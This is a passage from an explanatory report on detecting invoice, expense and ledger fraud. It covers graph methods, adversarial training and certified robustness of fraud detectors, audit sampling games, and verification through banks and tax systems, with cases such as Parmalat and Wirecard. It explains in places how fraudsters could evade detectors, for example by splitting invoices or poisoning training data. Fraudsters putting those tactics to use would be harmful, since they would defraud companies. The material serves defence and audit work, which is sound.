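Adding up each supplier's invoices over a period catches a large invoice split into smaller ones, such as the five that replaced one for $47,632.45, unless the forger spreads them over several periods or suppliers. Honest suppliers that bill every week will also exceed the limit, so the check needs a list of exceptions, which a dishonest supplier may try to get onto.

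### The order of events

Purchasing software records when each step happened and who did it. Process mining uses these records to reconstruct how work actually proceeds. One branch, conformance checking, compares each case with a model of the proper process and examines the deviations, as the review *Conformance checking* (2020) explains. At EarthWear, the order should come first, then the goods, then the payment. A purchase order created the day after the invoice arrived would be a deviation, even if the two documents agreed on every item and price.

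The result depends on the case, which is whatever the analyst chooses to trace through the system. *An Event Data Extraction Approach from SAP ERP for Process Mining* (2021) notes that a case could be an order, a single item, a delivery, an invoice or a payment. An analyst who traces only orders will miss any invoice that has no order.

An outsider can't record these events and has to rely on the company paying some invoices without an order. An insider can create the steps in the right sequence, but needs access rights for each one or an accomplice who has them. Companies also skip steps for legitimate reasons, such as an emergency repair. *Open ERP System Data For Occupational Fraud Detection* (2022) provides simulated purchasing and sales records with planted frauds, so researchers can test such methods without a company's confidential data.

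Auditors can also compare totals over time. *Anomaly Detection in Double-entry Bookkeeping Data by Federated Learning System* (2025) describes a 2021 audit system that adds up journal entries by week and month, forecasts the totals and flags large departures from the forecast. The system would probably flag $500,000 of sales that a manager invented in the last week of December, but if the manager added a little every month, the false sales would raise the forecast as well as the totals.

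### Links between people, suppliers and accounts

A fraudster who spreads invoices over several shell companies still has to collect the money. A graph can show that two of the companies use the same bank account, or that one belongs to an employee's relative. Each person, supplier, account, address and phone number is a point in the graph, and each recorded relation is a line between two points.

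Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Payroll Fraud Detection in Synthetic HR/ERP Graphs*, tested how well different methods find an employee who is secretly connected to a new supplier or a new hire. They generated the records of imaginary organisations and planted chains of different lengths:

- two links, when a supplier's bank account is also the employee's account
- three links, when the holder of the supplier's account is the employee's emergency contact
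- four links, when the account holder shares a phone number with the employee

Many honest people have such connections, so the researchers gave every fraud a benign twin with the same chain of connections. Each fraud differed from its twin only in records such as a declared conflict of interest, an authorisation to pay a relative or an independent approval. The 24 test organisations had 483,912 possible pairs, of which 576 were fraudulent.

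The table gives PR-AUC for each chain length. A method that found every chain but couldn't tell a fraud from its twin would have a PR-AUC of about 0.5. The last column gives the ROC-AUC for telling frauds from twins.

| Method | Two links | Three links | Four links | Fraud or twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that check direct matches and control records | 0.650 | 0.081 | 0.000 | 0.796 |
| Database query that follows chains | 0.282 | 0.220 | 0.104 | 0.500 |
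| Graph neural network | 0.442 | 0.501 | 0.272 | 0.674 |
| Gradient-boosted trees with chains and control records | 0.603 | 0.692 | 0.646 | 0.853 |

The rules were best at direct matches and almost useless beyond them. The query could follow longer chains, but it didn't use the control records, so it couldn't separate frauds from twins at all. The boosted trees used both kinds of information and beat the graph neural network, though the researchers had tuned only the trees.

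Chen and colleagues then generated larger organisations in which 2% of new hires and suppliers were fraudulent. When each organisation reviewed the 5% with the highest scores, the trees found 99.4% of the frauds and the rules found 66.8%. Real organisations may be much messier, and results on generated data can be misleading. One graph network had a PR-AUC of 0.997 on an earlier version of the test data, but the researchers discovered that the program that planted the frauds had left structural traces. A simple model given only the number of relations of each type that the people and suppliers had, and no chain between them, separated frauds from honest lookalikes with a ROC-AUC of 0.990.

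To avoid detection, a forger has to break at least one link in the chain or make the control records look right. When Chen and colleagues made 40% of the links to accounts, addresses and phones fail at random, the trees' score for four-link chains fell from 0.646 to 0.116. A fraudster could break a link more reliably than these random failures did by using an account in the name of a friend whom the company has no record of. The test tells us less about forged control records, because every planted fraud had at least one suspicious record. If an insider forged all of them, the fraud would look just like its benign twin.

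Researchers have also drawn graphs of the ledger itself, with accounts as points and entries as the lines between them. The survey *Graph-based Anomaly Detection and Description* (2014) describes work from 2009 that started with rule-based warnings, then adjusted each account's risk based on the accounts it traded with. This caught significantly more risky accounts than the rules alone at the same low false positive rate. *Anomaly Detection in Large Labeled Multi-Graph Databases* (2020) used a method called CODETECT to look for entries with unusual shapes in real ledgers. It found one entry that bundled together many unrelated bookings, which could let someone reclassify costs. The researchers considered the entry worth an audit but didn't establish fraud. The method is unlikely to flag an invented sale booked to the usual two accounts, because that is the most ordinary shape an entry can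 have.

Some frauds are visible only when several companies' records are compared. *Representation Learning on Graphs to Identifying Circular Trading* (2022) studies circular trading, in which firms sell to each other on paper to hide other false transactions. Suppose three firms each bill the next €100,000 plus €20,000 in VAT, with the third billing the first. Each firm collects €20,000 in VAT and pays €20,000, so none of them owes any tax on these sales. Every invoice matches a purchase in another firm's books, so only someone who can see all three firms' records will notice that the sales form a circle. A company's own auditor normally can't see the other firms' records, but a tax authority may be able to. Mexico, for example, has kept electronic records of all taxable transactions since 2014, according to *Identifying tax evasion in Mexico with tools from network science* (2021).

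### What agreement is worth

If two records contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, but the cause may be a typing error rather than fraud. The value of agreement between records depends on who wrote them. Ten documents in a loan application can match because one forger chose every number, and a language model makes it easier to keep them consistent.

The three attackers differ in which records they can make agree. An employee can make a receipt match the expense claim but not a colleague's claim for the same dinner. An outsider can match an invoice to a purchase order only after learning what the company ordered. A manager with ledger access can post an invented sale and, two weeks later, the invented customer's payment, with the right reference and amount. The ledger is then fully consistent, but the bank has no record of the payment.

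## Training and running detectors against an adaptive attacker

Companies still rely heavily on detectors that score one record at a time, and attackers can adapt to those. To counter this, a company can train its detector on records that a program has altered to fool it. It can also run the detector so that attackers learn less and have a harder time predicting which records people will check.

### Training on altered records

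Adversarial training builds the attack into the training. For each training record, a program looks for the permitted change that most increases the detector's error. It then adjusts the detector to reduce the error on the altered record, and repeats both steps many times. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, write the goal as

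min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δ of L(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ) ]

θ stands for the detector's adjustable numbers, xᵢ is a training record with label yᵢ, δ is a change within the attacker's budget, and L measures the error.

In the earlier invoice example, the stranger could change the amount but still needed a new bank account. Adversarial training would make the detector assign fewer points for the amount and more for the new account, similar to the version the stranger couldn't beat.

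Adversarial training is the most common defence in research on tabular data, appearing in 18 of the 53 papers that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed. It slows training because the program has to attack every record repeatedly.

In FraudBench, Zeng and colleagues tested adversarial training on a neural network and two simpler measures, clipping and an ensemble. Clipping pulls any value more than three standard deviations from the mean back to that limit. The ensemble averages the fraud probabilities from a logistic regression, boosted trees and a neural network. The table gives PR-AUC. On the first three datasets, the attack had to obey the rules and could change only the fields an attacker can edit. The fourth dataset's fields are anonymised, so the attack on it had neither restriction.

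| Dataset | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, adversarial training | Attack, clipping | Attack, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS payments | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov payments | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| CCFD payments | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

Adversarial training helped most on the loans, where the attacker could edit the fields that mattered. About 20% of the loans ended in default, so guessing would give a PR-AUC of about 0.20. The attack pushed the undefended model below that, and adversarial training fully reversed the drop, though the defended model was still weak.

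On IEEE-CIS, the attack lowered the score by only 0.021, and adversarial training then raised it by 0.041, about twice the loss. The extra gain may come from a model that is slightly better in general, or from chance, since scores varied by about 0.03 between runs. Results for the adversarially trained models without an attack would help to settle this, but Zeng and colleagues don't report them. On Sparkov, adversarial training recovered about 60% of the loss.

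Clipping failed because the attack moved each field by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, so hardly any altered value reached the limit. Clipping probably also removed useful information, because it gives a payment 20 standard deviations above the mean the same value as one three above it.

The ensemble's result on IEEE-CIS is hard to explain, because the same limited attack barely affected the neural network alone. Zeng and colleagues treat the ensemble as another kind of model to compare with the network, rather than as a defence of it. The ensemble scored best on CCFD, but scores there varied so much between runs that they are weak evidence about any of the defences.

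### Budgets in money

A tenth of a standard deviation means nothing to a thief. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, put a price on each change instead. Their first version of adversarial training assumes that the attacker will spend up to a fixed sum on every record. The second lets the sum depend on what the fraud would bring in:

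budget for a record = gain from the fraud − profit the attacker wants

A thief who wants at least $500 would spend up to $1,500 disguising a $2,000 payment, but wouldn't bother with a $200 one. Training can therefore concentrate on the records where missing a fraud would be expensive.

Attacks that keep to real prices and categories need thousands of queries to the model for each record, which is too slow for training. Kireev and colleagues therefore train against a simplified attacker who can also make some impossible changes, such as setting the card type to a value halfway between two types. This makes training practical, but the detector also learns to resist changes that nobody could make.

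In an experiment on the IEEE-CIS fraud dataset, the attacker could change the card type, email domain and device. Against an undefended neural network, the attacker could get nearly every record misclassified, at an average profit of $125. After the network was trained against attacks with a fixed budget, attackers had substantial success only if they spent more than the defender had assumed. A defender who assumed a $10 budget still lost heavily to an attacker with $1,000.

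Training with a fixed budget also worked poorly when the attacker cared about profit. On a dataset of home loans, one defence trained this way increased the attacker's average profit. Training with budgets based on the attacker's gain worked better against profit-seekers and about as well against attackers with a fixed budget, so Kireev and colleagues recommend it when the defender doesn't know the attacker's aims.

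The company has to estimate what each change would cost an attacker, but it only needs a lower bound. If it assumes that an established shell company costs $1,000 and the true price is $5,000, the defence still holds. A manager who can type anything into the ledger can make most changes for almost nothing.

### Tree models with a guarantee

The usual adversarial training needs gradients, which decision trees lack. Robust training for trees instead chooses splits that allow for how an attacker could change the inputs. Suppose ten fake invoices are for $5,000 to $5,500 and all the genuine ones are for less than $4,900. Ordinary training picks a split at $5,000 because it separates them perfectly, but a forger who can lower each amount by $600 gets all ten through. Robust training picks a split on whether the bank account is new, which may catch only eight but isn't affected by changes to the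 amount.

In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) add separate budgets for how far an attacker can raise or lower each field, because one direction often costs the attacker less. Their best model for detecting spam links on Twitter increased the cost of evasion 10.6-fold compared with ordinary training. Wider budgets generally lowered accuracy and raised the false positive rate, and did not always make the model more robust.

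Some tree models also allow a proof, called a certificate, that no change within the budget can alter a verdict. This proof is easiest to obtain for boosted stumps, which are trees with a single split each. Each stump tests only one field, so a program can find the attacker's best change to each field separately and add up the results.

For example, suppose a detector starts each invoice with a score of −2 and flags it if the final score is above 0. It adds 1 point if the amount is at least $4,000, another 1 if it is at least $9,000, and 2.5 if the supplier joined less than 30 days ago. A $9,300 invoice from a supplier that joined 10 days ago scores 2.5. If the forger can lower the amount by up to $1,000 and wait up to five days, the lowest score they can reach is 1.5, so the program certifies the verdict. If they can wait up to 20 days instead of five, they can reach −1, so the program can't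 certify it.

With deeper trees, several fields interact and the exact calculation becomes too slow for large models. Andriushchenko and Hein instead find the worst case for each tree separately and add up the results. A single change usually can't produce the worst case in every tree at once, so this method fails to certify some safe verdicts but never certifies an unsafe one. The method covers numerical fields, while categories such as account codes need other methods.

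*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) compared several kinds of tree model on a sample of 10,000 IEEE-CIS payments. An exact solver searched for changes that would fool each model.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 77% | 10% | 0.3 seconds |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 76% | 3% | 2.2 seconds |
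| GROOT (robust forest) | 77% | 76% | 2.5 seconds |
| Robust Trees (boosted) | 74% | 41% | 3.1 seconds |
| Robust Boost | 78% | 78% | 47 minutes |

GROOT gave almost the same protection as Robust Boost in a tiny fraction of the training time, and neither lost accuracy. But the attack could change each field by at most 0.00015. If the fields run from 0 to 1, that is $1.50 for amounts ranging up to $10,000. The models may do little to resist a forger who takes $500 off a bill.

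Gerlach and colleagues chose the size of the attack to change about a tenth of an ordinary forest's correct classifications, but here it changed almost nine tenths. The result seems to depend heavily on how the forest is tuned. They also warn that a model can appear robust just by giving most records the more common label, and that its accuracy doesn't reveal this.

### Autoencoders and other detectors without labels

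Ledger detectors usually have to be trained on normal records alone because there are no fraud labels. To get past an autoencoder, an attacker looks for changes to a record that reduce the reconstruction error. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (Lo, Oza and Patel, 2021) showed that such attacks work on several detectors of unusual images, and that defences designed for ordinary classifiers give only limited protection.

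An autoencoder may learn to copy details instead of learning what a normal record looks like. *ARAE* (2020) describes a network that trained only on pictures of the digit 8 but also reproduced a 1 perfectly. A ledger detector with this flaw would rebuild a false entry as well as a real one. *ARAE* uses adversarial training to push the network towards features that small changes can't disturb.

Without examples of fraud, this training covers only half of the problem. The program alters normal records to look odd, and the network learns to rebuild them properly anyway, but it is never trained on fraudulent records altered to look normal.

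Lo and colleagues therefore also restrict the compressed code itself, keeping only a few main directions of variation among normal examples. This removes much of whatever the attacker added. The reconstruction of an unusual record then looks like a normal record, so the reconstruction error is large. Losing so much information would harm a classifier, but a detector of this type only has to represent what is normal.

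The method improved robustness against eight attacks on image and video data, but nobody seems to have tried it on a ledger. It also addresses only records that are still odd after the attacker changes them, so it wouldn't expose the manager's invented sale.

A certificate is possible here too. Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, obtain one for sequences of numbers, such as weekly sales totals. The detector adds random noise to the sequence many times, scores each noisy copy and uses, say, the median score. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, a change of total size r can move the median no lower than the original scores' percentile

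Φ(−r/σ)

where Φ is the bell curve's cumulative probability. For a change as large as σ, that is the 16th percentile. If even the 16th percentile of the noisy scores is above the cut-off, no change of that size can hide the anomaly. Because the percentiles come from a sample, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty.

Liu and colleagues extend this to changes in timing, such as a manager moving a false sale to another week. The extension shortens the guaranteed distance, which can fall to zero if the totals vary a lot from week to week. Sales that jump at the end of every quarter may therefore get no guarantee. A certificate also guarantees only that the verdict is stable, so it can cover a missed fraud as well as a detected one.

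### Synthetic fraud as training data

A company with 20 confirmed cases of fraud can use a tabular generator to make 2,000 variations and train a supervised detector on them. This can help if future frauds resemble the 20, because the detector is trained on more combinations of amount, account and date. But the generator's only examples of fraud are those 20 cases, so it has no information about schemes that nobody has caught.

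In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) originally intended to use altered and blended network attacks as a stand-in for new ones. As a check, Zaro also removed one family of attacks at a time from the training data and tested the detectors on that family. The table shows the percentage of attacks each detector caught at a false positive rate of about 1%.

| Detector | Known attacks, altered to evade | Blends of two known attacks | New families of attack |
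|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7 | 94.8 | 76.2 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 99.7 | 93.4 | 40.2 |
| Convolutional network | 90.9 | 90.8 | 25.8 |
| Transformer | 94.6 | 70.6 | 22.8 |

The altered and blended attacks were much easier to detect than the new families. An exact search confirmed that almost no permitted alteration got past the two tree models, yet the boosted trees still missed most attacks from the new families. Zaro used the blends only for testing, but SMOTE makes synthetic frauds for training in much the same way. If blends already resemble the data a detector was trained on, adding more of them is unlikely to prepare it for new kinds of attack.

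Unsupervised detectors weren't a good fallback. At the same false positive rate, an isolation forest found 10.5% of the new attacks and an autoencoder found 4.6%, even though both had a ROC-AUC of around 0.9. Most of the attacks were more unusual than most normal traffic, but less unusual than the strangest 1% of it. These results come from network traffic rather than accounting data, but ledgers also have many odd, harmless entries.

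A detector may also learn to recognise the generator instead of the fraud. If one program made all the fraudulent examples and wrote their amounts with too many decimals, the detector could score perfectly in tests by counting decimals. It would then miss frauds made by a different generator or typed by a person. The detectors of generated tables and receipts described earlier often failed on sources they hadn't been trained on. A company can test for this by leaving one generator and one type of fraud out of the training data, then measuring recall on them at a fixed false positive rate.

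Training on very realistic synthetic frauds can also harm a detector. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (2026) tested methods that learn from a few labelled anomalies and many unlabelled records. The methods still worked fairly well when some anomalies were labelled normal, but much worse when normal records were labelled as anomalies. A synthetic fraud that looks just like an honest purchase has much the same effect as a normal record labelled as an anomaly, because it teaches the detector to flag honest purchases.

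### When the training data contains the fraud

An unsupervised detector learns to treat fake entries as normal if the ledger it trains on contains enough similar ones. The number needed depends on the method. For example, six identical entries are enough to fool a detector that measures the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour.

Fooling an autoencoder takes more fake entries, because it is trained to reduce the total error over all entries. In Schreyer and colleagues' experiment, the average error was 0.045 for regular entries and 0.248 for local anomalies. With those errors in a ledger of 100,000 entries, learning to rebuild 50 similar fakes as well as regular entries would reduce the total error by only 0.2%, so training would push the network only weakly to do so. With 2,000 fakes, which only a manager could post, the reduction would be about 8%.

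A detector that is regularly retrained can miss overbilling that grows gradually. Suppose a detector flags any supplier whose average bill is more than 20% above last year's, and the company updates the baseline every January. A supplier that raises its prices by 19% a year is never flagged, although its bills double in four years. If the company kept the first year's baseline, the detector would flag the supplier in the third year.

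The company can keep a fixed baseline, or train the detector on an earlier period that auditors have checked and score only new entries. But prices and products change for legitimate reasons, so an old baseline produces more false alarms every year. An old baseline also doesn't help if the fraud had already begun in the period it covers.

### Fields, scores and attempts

The simplest way to make a field useless to an attacker is to remove it from the detector. Kireev and colleagues blanked every field they assumed an attacker could change and measured how much worse the detector performed.

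| Dataset | Accuracy with all fields | Accuracy without editable fields | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| IEEE-CIS payments | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Home loans | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

The bot detector lost almost nothing. The payment model lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing, and the loan model lost more than two thirds. A more complicated defence is worth using only if it beats these figures, and on IEEE-CIS, adversarial training against a budget of $30 did not. For invoices, the fields that remain might include the supplier's payment history and the date somebody added its bank account, but anyone who can edit these fields, possibly including a manager, could still manipulate them.

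A company can also hide the detector's scores and reasons, so a rejected claimant learns only that the claim needs review. This blocks attacks that follow small changes in the score, but not attacks that need only the verdicts, such as HopSkipJump or the simulated card thief that learns from them in Lunghi and colleagues' experiments. Hiding the reasons also makes it harder for honest employees and suppliers to know what to correct. If a manager has a private copy of the detector, the auditor has more to gain from hiding which method and settings were chosen.

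An attacker who learns only from the detector's verdicts needs many attempts, and a company can limit them by, for example, blocking an account after three refusals. Suppose each attempt succeeds as often as the card thief's first 300 did, which was 15% of the time against the random forest and 72% against the neural network. Before being blocked, the thief would then average 0.5 successful payments against the forest and 7.7 against the neural network. A limit therefore works well only if the detector already stops most attempts.

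It also works only if the company can tell that the attempts come from the same person, which is easy with an employee but not with an outsider who returns under another name.

### Random selection

If auditors read only the 100 highest-scoring entries, a manager who keeps the false ones out of the top 100 is safe. Some random checks among the rest remove that certainty, though the chance of finding anything may be very small. If a ledger of 100,000 entries contains 50 fakes, the chance that 60 random entries include at least one is

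1 − (1 − 50/100,000)⁶⁰ ≈ 3%

Random checks work better if the auditor first narrows down where to look. If a shell company sent all 50 false invoices, any one of them is enough to expose it, so the auditor can randomly select suppliers instead of entries and check one invoice from each.

| What the auditor draws 60 from | Chance of drawing a fake |
|---|---|
| All 100,000 entries, 50 of them fake | 3% |
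| All 1,000 suppliers, one of them a shell company | 6% |
| The 120 suppliers added this year, including the shell company | 50% |
| 3,000 manual entries to revenue accounts, 50 of them fake | 64% |

Repetition helps too. With a fresh draw from all 1,000 suppliers every month, the shell company's chance of selection within a year is 52%.

### The game between detector and attacker

The last two rows of the table assume that the fraudster stays in the group the auditor has chosen. A fraudster who knows that auditors check new suppliers may take over an old one, so each side's best choice depends on the other's.

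Dalvi and colleagues analysed this kind of contest in *Adversarial Classification* (2004), using spam filters as their example. In their model, a spammer loses something by changing an email and gains something by getting it past the filter. They calculated the spammer's best response to an ordinary filter, and then the best filter against that response. The new filter made far fewer serious mistakes than the ordinary one, but the calculation assumed that each side knew what the other stood to lose and gain.

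Adversarial training follows similar reasoning, except that the defender commits to a detector first and expects the attacker to find its weaknesses. Research on strategic classification, in which people adjust what they report to get a better decision, also models their costs and gains. According to Kireev and colleagues, this research usually treats every favourable decision as equally valuable, which suits loan applications better than fraud, where the thief can choose how much to steal.

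*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) applies game theory to inspectors who can check only some of the possible targets. The supplier example shows the idea. Suppose a successful fraud brings in $50,000, getting caught costs the fraudster $450,000, and taking over an established supplier costs $25,000. If q is the chance of getting caught, the expected profit is

$50,000 − q × $500,000 − cost of the supplier

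There are 120 new suppliers and 880 established ones, and the company can check 60 in total.

| How the company uses its 60 checks | Expected profit with a new supplier | Expected profit with an established supplier |
|---|---|---|
| All on new suppliers | −$200,000 | $25,000 |
| Spread evenly over all 1,000 | $20,000 | −$5,000 |
| 14 on new suppliers, 46 on established ones | −$8,300 | −$1,100 |

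Only the third plan makes both frauds unprofitable on average. Under this plan, the company checks new suppliers about twice as often as established ones, because new ones are cheaper for a fraudster to set up. The company can publish these proportions, as long as nobody knows which suppliers it will draw.

The figures are invented, and a real company would have to guess them. The calculation also assumes that every check on a false supplier exposes it. If a reviewer recognises a well-made false invoice only half the time, the fraudster's expected profit under the third plan is about $20,800 with a new supplier and $11,900 with an established one.

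## Verifying records with sources the forger does not control

A reviewer who spots only half of well-made false invoices can phone the supplier and ask whether it sent the bill. The answer doesn't depend on how the invoice looks, so the statistical limit on telling fakes from real records doesn't apply. The forger has to control the answer too, for instance by bribing somebody at the supplier or getting the reviewer to dial the wrong number.

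Several such checks are better than one only if the forger has to defeat them separately. Suppose a forger has a 20% chance of faking any one reply. If three replies arrive through separate channels, the chance of faking all three is 0.8%. If they all pass through one mailbox that the forger has a 20% chance of getting into, the chance is still 20%.

### Order, delivery and invoice

Most of the evidence a company can use to check an invoice comes from its own records. In three-way matching, accounts payable compares the invoice with the purchase order and the receiving report. Suppose Printing Plus orders ten small machines at $350 each, and its software ignores price differences of up to 2%. An invoice charging $357 each would pass the price check.

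| | Order | Receiving report | Invoice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 10 | 9 | 10 | The software holds the bill, because one machine is missing |
| Unit price | $350 | Not recorded | $355 | Passes, because the difference is 1.4% |

A stranger's invoice for goods that nobody ordered fails at once. But a real supplier that has worked out the tolerance could add 1.9% to every price and collect an extra $38,000 a year on $2 million of orders.

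Matching also has gaps that people can exploit without forging a purchase order or receiving report. Companies pay some bills, such as rent, subscriptions and legal fees, without a purchase order, so an outsider's best option is to imitate one of those bills. Services have no physical delivery to check, so the "receiving report" for a consultant's work may be a single click by the manager who hired the consultant. In a small firm, one person may place the order, accept the delivery and approve the bill, so all three records come from the same person.

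Matching tests whether the company owes the money, but not who will receive it. A thief who has read a supplier's emails can copy a genuine invoice and change only the bank account, so the order number, quantity and price still match.

### The supplier's bank account

The U.S. Department of Justice describes a civil complaint alleging this kind of fraud. Hackers allegedly broke into a company's email and learned who handled its payments. They posed as a supplier the company owed money to, using an address that resembled the real one, and had the payment sent to their own account.

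When a supplier appears to request payment to a new account, the standard defence is a phone call. The company puts the change on hold, and an employee looks up the supplier's number in a contract or an older record, calls it, and asks the supplier to read out the new account number. A second employee then approves the change. The call takes a few minutes, and a company that skips it may have to bear the loss. Best Lawyers recounts a case in which a buyer of trucks received conflicting emails with different payment instructions and wired $570,000 to a fraudster. The court left the loss with the buyer because the buyer should have phoned the seller first.

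Calling a number supplied with a request does not verify the request, because a forger may control the number. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men over a scheme of this type. According to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026), the indictment alleges that the group used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice or image in calls to an employee. The supposed executive allegedly mentioned a confidential deal and told the employee to contact lawyers at a large law firm, whom the group also impersonated. Companies allegedly lost more than $129 million between July 2024 and February 2026, including $11.6 million from one British financial technology firm. The three men are awaiting extradition, and no court has tested the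 allegations.

An employee who spoke to those lawyers may have felt that a second party had confirmed the deal, but the same gang was behind both parties. A familiar voice on an incoming call is now weak evidence of who is speaking. An outgoing call to a number already on file is much better evidence, because the thief would have to take over that line or change the number beforehand. An insider could change the supplier's phone number in March and its bank account in June. Companies therefore need to protect contact details as carefully as bank details.

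Banks can also compare the name on a payment with the name on the account. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer this check before a transfer. It stops a thief who types a supplier's name above an unrelated account number, but it can miss an account opened in the supplier's name. Between 2013 and 2015, Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian who later pleaded guilty to fraud in New York, took more than $100 million from two American technology companies. He had registered a company in Latvia under the name of one of their Asian suppliers and opened bank accounts in that name, so a check of the name alone would probably have found a match.

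### Card and bank data

The most useful outside evidence for an expense claim is the payment record. If the employee used a company card, a receipt edited from $46.01 to $146.01 will not match the card issuer's data. If the employee used a personal card, they could upload a statement, but they could edit that too. A direct feed from the employee's bank prevents such edits but lets the employer see private spending.

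Card data is evidence of a payment, but not of its purpose. An employee can take friends to dinner on the company card, submit the genuine receipt and write "client meeting" on the claim. An employee can also buy a $600 flight on a personal card, claim it, cancel the ticket and keep the refund. A company would notice this only if it received refund data and kept checking for refunds after paying the claim. Cash payments leave no card record, which is a good reason to cap them.

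Inflating the amount is harder because the merchant has to take part. An employee's friend who runs a restaurant could charge the card $146 for a $46 meal and hand back $100 in cash. But the restaurant would then have to account for $100 of sales it never made, and the friend could reveal the scheme.

A manager who falsifies the ledger can defeat a check against bank data by moving real money. The company pays a friendly supplier $5,500 for something it doesn't need, and the money comes back as the invented customer's missing payment for the invented $5,500 job. The bank's records then agree with the ledger. The manager needs cash, at least one outside account and somebody to run it, and also has to hide the false purchase.

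### Asking a bank or customer directly

An auditor can check a bank balance or a customer's debt by asking the bank or customer to confirm it, a procedure called external confirmation. The auditor chooses the balance, finds the address independently, sends the request and receives the reply without the company handling either. In three large cases, at least one of these steps failed or allegedly failed.

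Parmalat, an Italian dairy company, claimed to hold about €3.95 billion at Bank of America at the end of 2002, in the name of its Cayman Islands subsidiary Bonlat. The complaint summarised in *Parmalat Finanziaria S.p.A*, a notice from the US securities regulator, alleges that neither the account nor the money existed and that Bonlat's auditors had relied on a forged confirmation. Parmalat admitted in December 2003 that it had overstated its assets by at least that amount.

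According to *Parmalat* (Dobson, 2004), the forgery got through because Grant Thornton relied on Parmalat's internal mail to deliver its letter to Bank of America. Auditors normally write to the bank themselves. The forger therefore had only to stop the letter from reaching the bank and did not have to deceive the bank itself. The quality of the forgery seems to have mattered little, since Dobson quotes a report in *The Economist* that calls the company's system for forging bank documents "crude, but effective".

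The same check worked once the auditor did it properly. In December 2003, after pressure from Italy's market regulator, Grant Thornton wrote to Bank of America. The bank replied that it had "no current account relationship" with Bonlat and that the earlier document was false, according to Accountancy Age's *Auditor caught up in Parmalat black hole*.

Wirecard, a German payments company, supposedly had €1.9 billion in trust accounts at two Philippine banks, BDO and BPI. In June 2020, both banks said the documents that Wirecard's auditor, EY, had received were false and that Wirecard was not their customer. Wirecard then announced that the money probably didn't exist, and filed for insolvency within days. BDO said one of its employees appeared to have made a false certificate. BPI suspended an assistant manager whose signature was on one of the documents.

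If those accounts are right, someone had help inside the banks, which is harder to arrange than diverting a letter. Auditors can guard against this by asking the bank's central confirmation department instead of a branch or official the company suggests, or by using electronic platforms that vet each bank's representatives in advance. Wirecard's earlier audits apparently had a simpler weakness. The *Financial Times* reported that for three years EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly about money it supposedly held for Wirecard, and had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and from Wirecard.

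In the most recent case, which is still in dispute, BlackRock's HPS Investment Partners and other lenders lent more than $500 million to telecoms companies owned by Bankim Brahmbhatt. The loans were secured by receivables, meaning money that customers owed. The lenders sued in August 2025, alleging that many or all of the receivables were invented. Nicholson reports in *BlackRock’s HPS Among Lenders Suing Telecom Exec for Alleged $500M Fraud* that emails confirming more than $26 million of these debts came from internet domains resembling those of real telecoms companies. For example, messages in the name of the Belgian company BICS came from belgacomics.com, but its real domain is bics.com. BICS called this a "confirmed fraud attempt".

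Investigators later identified 26 false confirmations in the names of 18 telecoms companies, covering about $158 million, according to allegations described in Bar & Bench's *Gujarat High Court freezes Bankai Group CEO's assets*. Brahmbhatt's lawyer told the *Wall Street Journal* that he disputes the fraud allegations, according to The American Bazaar. In November 2026 the Gujarat High Court froze assets belonging to Brahmbhatt and associates under an interim order, which required only a prima facie case. In September the bankrupt companies were still trying to verify their own books, according to ElevenFlo's *Broadband Telecom Wins Third Plan Exclusivity Extension Into 2027*.

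The allegations don't mention AI, and registering a lookalike domain doesn't require it. According to NE Herald's *From NY to Mauritius*, which draws on the *Wall Street Journal*, the lenders had arranged random checks on customers. Random checks don't help if the forger can answer for whichever customer the reviewer picks, so the reviewer has to get the customer's address from a source other than the borrower, such as the customer's own website.

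On-time payments don't prove that a debt is real either. The lawsuit alleges that the borrowers used new loans to pay the interest on old ones. A lender gets better evidence by having the borrower's customers pay into an account the lender controls and checking which bank account each payment comes from. A borrower could still send money in a customer's name, but would need real cash to cover every invented debt.

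Where a company keeps its records can also make them less independent. Bloomberg Law's *Telco Company Accused of Fraud by HPS Seeks to Subpoena Vendor* (2025) reports that an Indian supplier linked to the founder had access to the bankrupt company's servers and kept its emails and customer data. The officer in charge of the restructuring had to ask a court for permission to examine the supplier.

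### Invoices that pass through the tax authority

Some countries have put a third party between the supplier and the buyer. Governments built these systems to collect value added tax (VAT), but the systems also make it harder to send an invoice in someone else's name.

| System | How it works | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | The supplier sends a structured file to the tax authority's exchange system, which checks it and delivers it to the buyer | Almost all domestic invoices between businesses since 2019 |
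| Mexico | An authorised provider checks the invoice and adds a digital seal and a unique number, which the buyer can look up on the tax authority's website | Compulsory for businesses generally since 2014 |
| EU, cross-border sales | Businesses exchange structured invoices and report the data to their tax authorities almost immediately | From 1 July 2030 |
| EU, older domestic systems | Countries adapt their existing reporting systems to the common rules | By 2035 |

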